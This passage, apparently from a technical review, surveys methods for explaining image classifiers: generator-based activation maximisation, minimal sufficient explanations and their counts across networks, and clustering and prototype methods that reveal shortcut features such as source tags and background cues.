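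Both experiments are good evidence that the classifier strongly influences the picture, but weaker evidence that it is responsible for a particular object in the background. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in the picture for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the classifier responds to grass. But the generator learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers often stand on grass, so a code that produces a mower may also produce grass.

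Even with this generator, searches from different random starts often produced much the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they produced close-ups against a green background, similar to the nine highest-scoring training photographs. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) added a trained model of which codes are plausible. The search then moved much more readily between different pictures, and their variety came closer to that of the class's photographs.

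Most of that added variety must come from the new model of plausible codes, because Nguyen and colleagues report that it was the only difference between the two methods. The search also added random noise, but too little to matter (a factor of 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 1 for the class). For one display of the results, they drew 2,000 pictures and discarded those with a class probability below 97%. The remaining pictures show that the classifier recognizes the class in many settings, but it may be responding to the same flower head in all of them.

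*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine from their brain activity, describes the same difficulty in that field: a powerful text-to-image generator can produce a convincing picture of the right category from very little information. As the brain signal weakens, the result approaches the generator's typical picture of that category. One check is to give the generator the true internal features of a known image and see whether the image comes back. In this test, text-guided generators return images with a similar meaning but a different appearance.

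Another check is to change the generator while keeping the target the same. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), also about decoding brain activity, compares pictures made from the same target features by adjusting pixels directly, by fitting an untrained generator, and by guiding a pretrained diffusion model. If all three methods produced the same content when applied to a classifier, that content would be less likely to come from any one generator.

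### Recent methods with diffusion models and reference photographs

Newer methods often use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text descriptions. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words to use in the description. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The search then adjusts the language model's input so that the words it fills in produce higher-scoring images. The method produces both a readable description and a set of images.

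A comparison in *DEXTER* shows how much the generator can do without any search. It covers 30 ImageNet classes, half of them examples of core features, which belong to the object, and half examples of spurious features, such as a typical background. Carnemolla and colleagues made 100 pictures per class from different descriptions and measured how well they activated the classifier. Each score appears to be the number of pictures out of 100 that succeeded.

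| Description given to the generator | Spurious | Core | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Words found by DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For core features, the search improved scores very little over the class name alone. A high score there mostly means that Stable Diffusion and the classifier represent the object's appearance similarly. The 20-point gain for spurious features is more interesting because the class name does not mention them. However, this gain is uncertain, since each average covers only 15 classes and results varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 to 39 points.

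Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether a misleading start would distort the result, for example by putting "lion" into the initial description for the class "tiger". The search still found content that fitted the class. This suggests that misleading starting words do not distort the result, but the test does not rule out that the generator influenced it, because the generator stayed the same.

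Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, dealt with this influence by comparing two classifiers. Their search begins with the description "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. It then adjusts the initial noise and the text guidance to maximise

p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the class. Both classifiers judge the same picture, so a picture that is merely typical of the class should raise both probabilities and gain little. What remains is content to which only one of them responds.

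One of the two classifiers was CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, and the other was trained on ImageNet. The search found that CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then looked for real photographs of the same kinds and got the same results. This check matters more than the realism of the synthetic images, because evidence from real photographs doesn't depend on the generator.

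*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses real reference photographs instead of a generator. For each filter in a few layers, the search sorts the activations from all positions by size and changes the picture until they match the sorted activations of the photographs. If a filter for dogs' heads responds at only a few positions in the photographs, a picture full of dogs' heads is a poor match. Matching the activations in this way reduces the repeated fragments common in activation maximisation.

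The reference photographs then do part of the generator's job. For a whole class, Görgün and colleagues choose them at random from that class, so a different selection could lead to a different facet. Background that is common in the photographs can also appear in the generated picture, whether or not it affects the class score. For hidden units, they reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. They compared the method with earlier ones on five ImageNet networks, measuring how often the pictures got the intended label, how closely their statistics matched those of real images, and whether a separate model recognised the class. These measures test whether a picture is recognisable and typical, but such a picture may still not show what the classifier relies on.

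### Responding to a facet and needing it

Even a picture unaffected by a generator shows only that its content raises the score. In the earlier additive example, a feeder alone can be enough for the label "hummingbird". But removing the feeder from a photograph that also shows the bird would only lower the score from 8 to 5. If no other class scores above 2, the label would stay the same, so the feeder raises that photograph's score but is not necessary for its label.

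Adding a visual cue is a more direct test of whether a classifier responds to it than looking at a finished picture. Carnemolla and colleagues had a language model write a report on the pictures for each class, then added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the description given to the image generator. The classifier's activation rose, which is evidence that it responds to these cues but not that they are necessary.

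Their example of the class "dog sled" shows why the difference matters. They made pictures for the five hidden units that were most active for this class in a ResNet-50. None of the pictures showed a sled, and human annotators classified all five as spurious. This is a good reason to suspect that the network recognises dog sleds by their surroundings. But the last hidden layer has another 2,043 units, some of which may respond to the sled. Only tests on photographs with the sled or the surroundings removed could show which of the two the label depends on.

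## Parts of one image that are each enough for the label

Hiding parts of a real photograph can show whether a part is enough for the label and whether it is necessary. A part can be enough without being necessary. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) gives the example of a school bus, which a classifier recognised with high probability from one region of the photograph, and also from the photograph without that region.

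### What counts as enough

A minimal sufficient explanation is a part of the image that is enough for the label and would stop being enough if any of it were removed. To find one, researchers have to decide what to put in place of the hidden pixels and what counts as keeping the label. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) replaces each hidden pixel with its average value in the dataset and requires the class probability to reach a fixed threshold. It calls the result a sufficient input subset. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) requires at least 90% of the probability that the complete image gets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) requires only that the class still ranks first, however low its probability.

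The number of explanations can depend on the threshold. In the additive hummingbird example, the bird adds 5 to the score and the feeder adds 3. If the threshold is 3, each is an explanation on its own, but if it is 4, only the bird is. Finding two sufficient parts is therefore not evidence of a disjunctive rule.

Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an invented program that rates film reviews. The program returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". A review with both "good" and "nice" is rated 0.7. "Nice" alone would produce the same rating, while "good" alone would produce 0.6, which is 86% of it. So if a word must produce at least 90% of the rating by itself to count as an explanation, only "nice" counts, but if 85% is enough, "good" counts too.

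Sufficient explanations can also leave out pieces of evidence that cancel each other. Another of Camburu's programs adds up the opinions in a beer review that praises the appearance and the smell but criticizes the taste. The opinions about smell and taste cancel exactly, so the appearance is enough for the overall rating and the explanation omits the other two.

### Searching for several explanations

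The method in *What made you do this?* starts from the full image and hides one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal lowers the class probability least. It continues until every pixel is hidden, because the probability can fall below the threshold and then recover. The pixels hidden last tend to matter most, so the method restores pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the first explanation. The method then hides them permanently and repeats the search on the rest of the image, stopping when the remaining pixels can't bring the probability up to the threshold.

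Carter and colleagues show that the method works for two simple rules for combining detectors. Suppose each detector responds to a different pattern, every pattern is present, and each detector needs all of its pixels to reach the threshold. The method then returns one explanation per pattern if the class score is the maximum of the detectors' outputs, and a single explanation containing all the patterns if the score is the minimum. They also applied the method to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. In one review, it found three separate groups of words that were each enough for a positive aroma rating.

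Camburu points out that the method can miss some explanations because they cannot share pixels. If a classifier needs a bird's beak together with either a wing or the tail, the first explanation includes the beak, so the method cannot find the second. The search is also slow, taking about 1.3 billion runs of the classifier to find one explanation of a 224-by-224 image.

Shitole and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. That still leaves 2⁴⁹ combinations, about 560 trillion, so they used a beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. The search starts with the patches that a heatmap marks as most important. At each step, the widest version adds each of 15 further patches to each of its 15 combinations, then keeps the 15 results with the highest class probability. The search continues until combinations reach 90%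 of the probability for the complete image.

For VGGNet, a convolutional network, about 80% of ImageNet photographs had an explanation of ten patches (a fifth of the image) or fewer. In 18% of the photographs, the search found more than one explanation with no patches in common. When two explanations could share one patch, the figure rose to 31% (16% had two explanations, 8% had three, 5% had four and 2% had five). Another 59% had exactly one, which leaves 10% unaccounted for. If all of those had more than five explanations, 41% of the photographs would have more than one.

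Shitole and colleagues report an average of 4.51 explanations per image when one shared patch is allowed, but this does not fit their percentages. The search returns at most 15 explanations per image, and even if the remaining 10% of photographs all had 15, the average would be about 2.95. They also give three as the most common number, although 59% of the photographs had one.

The percentages seem more reliable than the averages. Chockler and colleagues later ran the same software on VGG19, a version of VGGNet, and found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 17% of 3,923 photographs, close to the original 18%. In a later summary, Li, a co-author of the original paper, also reports about 30% with one shared patch.

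### Showing people more than one explanation

A structured attention graph displays several explanations of one image. It has up to three minimal sufficient explanations at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one, it shows copies with one patch removed, then copies with another patch removed, each labelled with its class probability. The graph stops where the probability falls below 40%.

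In one example, VGGNet labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". The graph shows that a fence on the beach gave that class a probability of 52% by itself and more than 83% with its reflection. The reflection without the fence was not enough for the label.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether such graphs help people predict a classifier's behaviour. They divided 60 engineering students into three groups and gave each student ten questions. Each question showed two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden, and the student had to pick the version that the classifier would give the higher class probability. Students with a structured attention graph got 8.6 right on average. Those with a heatmap got 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the type of heatmap, barely better than guessing.

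The advantage is large, but the test favoured the graphs. Li explains that each photograph had several explanations, and the graphs show directly what happens when patches disappear. Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs, and scores were significantly lower when they saw only the sufficient parts, without the copies that had patches removed. A list of explanations was therefore less useful than the complete graph. Reading the graphs also took about 70% longer than reading the heatmaps.

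### Searches from random places

A fixed grid can miss an explanation that does not fit its squares. MultEX, the method of Chockler and colleagues, works with individual pixels and starts from random places. It first ranks the pixels by causal responsibility. A pixel has a responsibility of 1 if hiding it alone changes the label. If the label changes only when the pixel is hidden together with others, its responsibility is 1/k, where k is the number of pixels in the smallest such group, including the pixel itself.

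Suppose the bird and the feeder are one pixel each. Under the conjunctive rule, hiding either one removes the label, so each has a responsibility of 1. Under the disjunctive rule, only hiding both removes the label, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Calculating responsibility exactly would take far too long for a real image, so MultEX estimates it by hiding large random blocks, dividing the important ones into smaller blocks, and combining the results of several random divisions.

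It then places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and hides everything outside it. If the classifier does not give the visible part the label, MultEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, moves it towards pixels with more responsibility. Once the label appears, MultEX hides the whole circle and restores its pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. After many such searches, it keeps the largest set of explanations that overlap no more than the user allows. Explanations made of distant pieces are harder to find this way, because one circle has to contain all the pieces.

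For ResNet50 on the same 3,923 photographs, MultEX found more than one non-overlapping explanation in 1,871 cases (48%) when an explanation had to reach 90% of the original probability. The grid search found more than one in 30%. Without the probability requirement, the MultEX figure rose to 3,590 cases (92%). Results for two other networks show that the requirement affects some classifiers far more than others:

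| Classifier | More than one explanation, 90% of original probability | More than one explanation, top label only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, a newer convolutional network | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 5% | 31% |

More photographs have several explanations for ResNet50 than for ConvNeXt under the stricter definition, but fewer do under the looser one. Chockler and colleagues explain the ConvNeXt result by saying that the network needs few pixels to choose a label but many to assign it high confidence. A count of explanations therefore means little without its definition, and comparing two networks under only one definition can mislead.

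The looser definition can still reveal possible shortcut features. For a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", MultEX found three sufficient parts. Two contained part of the racket and gave the class a probability of about 23%. The third contained part of the player's shorts and gave it 25%. The shorts may be a shortcut, since tennis clothes often appear near rackets, but the experiment does not show that they affect the label when the racket is visible.

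Li describes a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A heatmap highlighted a printed character in the corner of some images, and the researchers confirmed that this character was enough for the network to diagnose the disease. Removing such characters from the data made networks considerably more accurate on new data. That improvement is much better evidence of a harmful shortcut than a sufficient region alone.

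### Many explanations from one feature

Even with a fixed definition of an explanation, the number of explanations does not always equal the number of features. Chockler and colleagues give a counterexample in a proof. Their classifier checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, rounding down for odd numbers, and they apply it to an entirely green image. The classifier uses only one feature, the amount of green, but any half of the pixels is a minimal sufficient explanation.

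With four pixels, there are six ways to choose two, so there are six explanations. With the 49 patches of the 7-by-7 grid, there are about 63 trillion ways to choose 24. No classifier could have more explanations for an image of that size, because a minimal explanation can never contain another one.

Forbidding overlap reduces the number of explanations, but several can still come from the same feature. The 49 green pixels contain two separate groups of 24, each enough for the label. If the classifier needed only four green pixels, they would contain 12 separate explanations. Similarly, if a real classifier responds to fur or feathers, each large enough patch of them could count as another explanation.

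Counting explanations can also undercount features. A conjunctive rule, which requires both of two features, has only one explanation, and so does an additive rule with a high enough threshold. A coarse grid also cannot separate two features in the same patch.

### Disjunctive and compositional networks

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied how networks combine parts of an image by hiding pieces of the explanations for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They call a network disjunctive if it can recognise an object from any of several small combinations of patches. They call it compositional if many patches contribute jointly and the probability falls only gradually as patches are hidden.

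The measure is the number of sub-explanations, which are smaller subsets of an explanation that keep at least half of the original probability. If an explanation has four patches and each contributes a quarter of the probability, it has ten sub-explanations, because any one or two patches can be removed. If removing any single patch makes the probability fall below half of its original value, the explanation has no sub-explanations.

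| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained partly to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| ConvNeXt-T with smaller filters and layer normalisation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| The same with batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

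The last two rows are the most informative because the two networks differ only in normalisation, the step that keeps activations in a similar range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales the channels together. Switching to batch normalisation removed 78% of the sub-explanations and had an equally large effect in Swin-T. Jiang and colleagues found that with batch normalisation, a few channels had much higher peak activations than the rest. They suggest that these channels dominate the prediction, so losing the patches that activate them lowers the probability sharply.

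The change made the network much less compositional, but the number of minimal sufficient explanations was 9.3 in both versions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to be disjunctive, with more and smaller explanations, and that transformers tend to be compositional. The newer convolutional networks they tested fit this description, but the older ones fit it less well. ResNet50 and VGG19 had slightly smaller explanations than the ordinary transformers, but also fewer of them.

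The original ConvNeXt-T averaged about ten explanations per image, each of about six patches, and 5,360 sub-explanations. But ten explanations of six patches have at most 620 distinct smaller subsets. Either a minority of photographs with much larger explanations raised the average, or the procedure counted some subsets more than once. The comparison between the two kinds of normalisation is easier to trust than the absolute counts, because the average number and size of explanations were nearly the same for both.

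### Masked images and overinterpretation

All these methods test a classifier on pictures that are mostly black, grey or blurred. It has probably never trained on anything similar, so its responses may reveal little about how it classifies complete photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. They chose which pixels to keep with the earlier method of hiding the least important ones first. People saw nothing meaningful in what remained, but the networks classified these images as accurately as the complete ones and were slightly more confident.

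Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant. They argue that the pixels carry real information, because new networks trained only on these reduced images were almost as accurate on test images reduced in the same way. This would make the remaining pixels a kind of shortcut in the dataset. But the original network determined which pixels to keep, so their arrangement may reveal the class it predicted, and a new network could learn from that arrangement instead of from the colours.

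Other networks were much less accurate on the selected pixels. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected for it. On the same images, another ResNet18 trained from a different random start reached only 25.8%, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues conclude that a network can classify CIFAR-10 images using many different statistical patterns, which agrees with the evidence that training seeds affect what a network learns.

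But the result would look much the same if the search had found pixels that exploit one network's unusual reactions to nearly black images. The search has a lot of freedom, because there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. It has far less with a coarse grid, which Jiang and colleagues mention as one reason for using one.

The results also depend on what replaces the hidden parts of the image. Black patches create sharp edges that are not in the photograph, and Shitole and colleagues found explanations of a given size for more images when they blurred the hidden parts instead. But a lightly blurred object may still be recognisable, so Li recommends checking that the class probability is close to zero when the whole image is blurred.

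### Stricter definitions

One reply to the objection is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, illustrate why with a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of its pixels was enough for ResNet50 to choose the label "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changed the label to a young newt, although ResNet50 labelled the complete photograph "ladybug". The first set was therefore sufficient only against the background used to test it.

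Kelly and Chockler define a multi-context explanation as a part of the image that keeps the label under several different maskings. For example, the hidden area could be black in one test and part of another photograph in the next. An explanation that passes every test is less likely to depend on one particular background. Their experiments use only one masking colour, so they do not show how many of the usual explanations would still keep the label if the background changed.

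They also define a complete explanation, a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the label. The label stays when only these pixels are visible and changes when only these pixels are hidden. The second test usually produces a more natural image because it leaves the rest of the photograph intact. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the complete explanation, which included the muzzle, changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The network apparently needed those pixels to tell a colobus from a guenon, but not to recognise a monkey.

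However, complete explanations can't serve as a list of alternative reasons for the label. Under the disjunctive hummingbird rule, the bird and the feeder are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, so the only complete explanation contains both. More generally, Kelly and Chockler prove that two complete explanations always overlap if they hold under every partial masking of the image. If they did not overlap, hiding the second would leave the first visible. The label would then have to stay because the first is sufficient and change because the second is necessary, which is impossible.

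Complete explanations are also much larger than sufficient ones. Across three networks and three datasets, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image on average, while complete explanations that also matched the original probability covered about 53%. For one photograph of a washbasin, such a complete explanation covered 82% of the image.

Under the strictest requirement, an explanation must keep the label the same whatever the hidden pixels contain. Researchers call such an explanation abductive. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) uses the example of a classifier with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs yes if at least one input is yes. When both inputs are yes, there are exactly two abductive explanations, one for each input. These explanations do not depend on a background or a random start, and a complete enumeration can prove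 that there is no third.

This guarantee takes a lot of computation. Even checking whether one set of values fixes the label is intractable in general. Kelly and Chockler note that efficient methods depend on assumptions that image classifiers do not satisfy. One is that adding evidence for a label never removes the label, but the ladybug example shows that it can.

An exact list can still contain far more explanations than the number of features the classifier uses. In an example based on one by Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier has five yes-or-no inputs but uses only the fifth. In the data, the fifth input is yes exactly when at least two of the other four are. If all five are yes, any pair of the first four guarantees the label, which gives six explanations besides the correct one.

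Cooper and Amgoud remove such extras with a coverage rule, which discards an explanation if another one applies to all the same possible cases and to some others. The fifth input covers every case with the label yes, while each pair covers only some of them, so only the correct explanation remains. The rule would not help with the green pixels, because each half of the image covers cases that the others do not.

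The rule can also discard a feature that the classifier responds to. Suppose the classifier assigns the label "hummingbird" if an image contains a bird or a feeder, and feeders never appear without birds in the permitted inputs. The bird then covers every case that the feeder covers, so the rule removes the feeder, even though a photograph of a feeder alone would still get the label.

### From one image to a class

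Explanations of single photographs do not show which combinations matter across a class. Li describes an early attempt to summarise a whole class with a few learned concepts, but these concepts tended to merge alternative features. For downy woodpeckers, one concept marked the red spot on the heads of males but a different area on females, which lack the spot. A single concept meaning "this or that" can reproduce the network's output very well while hiding that there are two features.

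Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, keep the alternatives separate as a list of rules. They divide each photograph into small regions and name each region, such as "head" or "wing", by matching it to a similar photograph in which people have labelled the parts. A beam search then finds minimal sufficient explanations with the 90% threshold. Each explanation is rewritten in part names as a rule, such as "head, wing and beak". The method chooses the rule that covers the most photographs, then the rule that covers the most of those left, and so on.

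Several rules can cover the same photograph, but it counts only towards the first of them on the list. Suppose two rules each cover six photographs, with four in common. The first rule is counted for six photographs and the second for only two. The reported shares therefore do not measure how much the network relies on each combination.

The names can also be wrong. On average, the matching gave the correct part name to about 84% of regions across 158 classes. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that a rule that covers one class may be true of others, since many birds have a head, a wing and a beak.

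In a second version, the rules describe how parts are arranged, such as "head above body". Rathore and Tadepalli removed relations involving the background because they did not consider them meaningful, and the rules then covered fewer photographs. The background relations may be the most important ones to keep when looking for shortcuts the classifier uses.

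## Groups of images within a class and the internal units behind them

A rule such as "head, wing and beak" can include only parts that people have named, so it misses any reason nobody thought of. Another way to summarise a class is to compute an explanation for each of its photographs and sort the explanations into groups without naming anything in advance. If a network reaches the label in different ways, the groups may reveal them.

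### Sorting heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called spectral relevance analysis. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The first step is to compute a heatmap for every photograph of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the class score and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The resulting pixel values add up to the class score.

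The second step shrinks every heatmap to a 20-by-20 grid. The third links each heatmap to the few others it most resembles, then looks for sets of heatmaps with many links inside the set and few to the outside. To find them, the method builds the matrix

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L, numbers that can be calculated from any such matrix, indicate how many groups there are. Each completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero. Four heatmaps linked only in two pairs give 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one of them is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still points to two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps (in a rescaled version of L), so the data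 suggest the number of groups. Finally, a person inspects each group to see what its heatmaps have in common.

The main example is the class "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. The analysis found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. The other two highlighted a small text tag naming the photograph's source, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs have this tag.

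These four groups came from a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that computes statistics of small image patches and takes a weighted sum of them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on a neural network that recognised horses about equally well (average precision of 81.6%, against 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier), its heatmaps formed a single group. The horse result is good evidence that the method can find different strategies, but not that a neural classifier used four of them.

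Clustering the photographs themselves also gave a single group, so the groups don't simply reflect different kinds of photograph. Edited images confirmed the role of the tag. When the researchers removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

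The two tag groups therefore share one feature. They probably separated because shrinking upright and wide photographs to the same square grid puts the tag in different places or gives it a different shape. The grid records where the relevance lies but not what is there, so the grouping can split one feature that appears in two places or combine two features that appear in the same place.

The evidence for the hurdles is weaker because it comes from comparing photographs with and without them. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles. But the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles often show a jumping horse from the front, so the pose may explain the network's better results. Editing out the hurdles would separate their effect from that of the pose, just as a similar edit isolated the effect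 of the tag.

The neural network's most interesting class was "aeroplane". One small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded wide photographs by repeating the border pixels, which adds plain strips of sky when the aeroplane is in flight. They had missed the highlighted edges when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

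They tested the group by changing the padding. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score, and random noise lowered it most. On photographs without aeroplanes, strips of plain sky blue raised the aeroplane score. This shows that the network responds to the strips, but most of its heatmaps highlighted the aeroplane itself, so the strips are probably an additional feature rather than the main one.

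*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies the same analysis to handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps form two groups, which the study interprets as classification by colour and by shape. This matches how the researchers made the data. Recolouring the red zeros would test more directly whether the classifier depends on the colour.

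### Sorting by internal units

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, avoid the problem of position by stopping the backward calculation at a hidden layer. This gives each photograph a list of numbers, where each number is one unit's share of the class score (or one channel's share, in a convolutional layer). The list stays much the same if a flamingo moves to another part of the picture.

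The method then fits a Gaussian mixture to the lists for one class. This fitting assumes that the lists form several bell-shaped clouds and finds the centre and shape of each. Each centre is a prototype, which the researchers illustrate with the training photographs closest to it.

The starting images for the synthetic grocery stores and peppers came from clustering by activation. Clustering by relevance differs because a unit can be very active in a photograph but have no influence on the class score, and its relevance is then close to zero. To compare the two approaches, Dreyer and colleagues mixed photographs from eight related animal classes and tested how often a new photograph was closest to the prototype of its own class. With relevances, this happened 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% with activations and 12.5% by guessing. This supports using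 relevances, but separate classes are probably easier to tell apart than groups within one class, because the network has learned to distinguish classes.

The user chooses the number of prototypes. With one prototype for "fireboat", the closest photographs showed boats spraying water. With two or four, boats that were not spraying also got a prototype. For "carton", photographs of cats in cardboard boxes at first appeared only as outliers, but got their own prototype when the number increased.

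More prototypes give a more detailed but less stable picture. When the researchers fitted the mixture to different parts of the data, the prototypes matched each other less well as their number grew. The researchers also set units to zero, starting with those most relevant to the nearest prototype, and measured how far the class score fell. Using more prototypes helped identify the most important 10% of units, but made no significant difference when removal continued until no units were left. None of these tests gives a correct number of groups.

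Setting units to zero shows that they affect the score, but not which content in the photograph activates them. In the carton photographs, units that respond to cats had high relevance. Replacing the cat with another object, or showing a cat without a box, would test the cat's effect on the score more directly.

The class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, is better evidence of a second reason. One prototype represents soldiers in uniform whose heads were cropped out of the photographs. The helmet is not in these pictures, so it can't be what raises their score. Units that respond to uniforms were highly relevant for this group, while a unit that responds to dome shapes had almost no relevance.

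### Splitting the class score into components

For each photograph, Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the hummingbird feeder, multiply the activation of every unit in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class. These products add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The researchers then apply principal component analysis to the lists of products for all training photographs of the class. This finds the directions in which the lists vary most, each at right angles to the others.

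If v is one of these directions, its contribution to the score of a photograph is

(sum of the entries of v) × (position of the photograph along v)

where the position is measured from the average photograph. Suppose there are only two units, and in one photograph they contribute 2 and 1 more than average. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the photograph's position is 2.12 and the sum of the entries is 1.41, so the contribution is 3. Along (0.71, −0.71), the position is 0.71 but the entries add up to zero, so the contribution is zero. A direction can therefore separate the photographs of a class well without affecting the score at all.

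The network has 2,048 components per class, too many to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the most variation, generated a synthetic image for each, and selected the ten whose images gave the class the highest probability. A person then looked at each synthetic image, five training photographs and their heatmaps, which took about 45 seconds per class. They chose to inspect ten components, so ten is not an estimate of the number of features.

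A component does not always match a single feature. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to photographs with a visible feeder and another to photographs with only part of a feeder. When the researchers searched nine million other photographs for images that activated the feeder component, many of the results showed red flowers and no bird. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the component may represent something red and flower-like that the two share.

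This method has the most extensive tests on real photographs of any in this section. For each of 100 shortcut features, the team collected 75 photographs that showed the feature without the class object. In the fireboat example, the classifier labeled many photographs of fountains with a water jet "fireboat", which is much stronger evidence that it relies on the jet than a separate group of images of spraying boats.

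Networks also differed on these photographs. A vision transformer trained only on the 1,000 standard classes gave a real class member a higher probability than a shortcut photograph about 85% of the time. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet collection did so about 92% of the time. That collection has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, such as bird feeders and flags, so training on it rewards telling them apart from hummingbirds and flagpoles. The shortcuts still had a strong effect for some classes, including "flagpole".

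### Testing six prototypes together

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, test prototypes by assembling a new image from them. They collect up to 60 photographs that the network assigns to a class, whether or not the label is correct. At each position in a hidden layer, they weight the activations by how much that position supports the class, and discard positions that count against the class. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the activations as sums of patterns that can add up but never cancel. They use six patterns for every class.

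For each pattern, they search 50,000 photographs for the crop that matches it best. They stack the six crops into one tall image and check whether the network gives it the original label. Crops from photographs of the class might pass this test simply because they show the object, so a stricter version uses only photographs to which the network gives another label. These are the shares of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that passed:

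| Network and layer | Crops from any photograph | Crops only from photographs with another predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet34, last convolutional layer | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |

In one example, ResNet50 labelled the stacked image "basketball", although the six crops in it came from photographs that the network had labelled as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. With 1,000 possible labels, a success rate of 71% is far above chance, so the patterns capture something that the network uses. The layers are harder to compare because the crops for the last layer were 74 pixels wide and those for the earlier layer only 32, so the smaller crops had less than a fifth of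 the area.

The test uses all six crops at once, so it gives less evidence about whether the class has several features. One crop could be enough for "basketball" even if the other five were irrelevant, or all six might show versions of the same texture. Running the network on each crop alone would show which crops are sufficient in that image, and running it on the stack with one crop missing would show which are necessary. The stricter test excludes photographs by predicted label, so some crops may still show the class object if the network labelled the photograph as something else.

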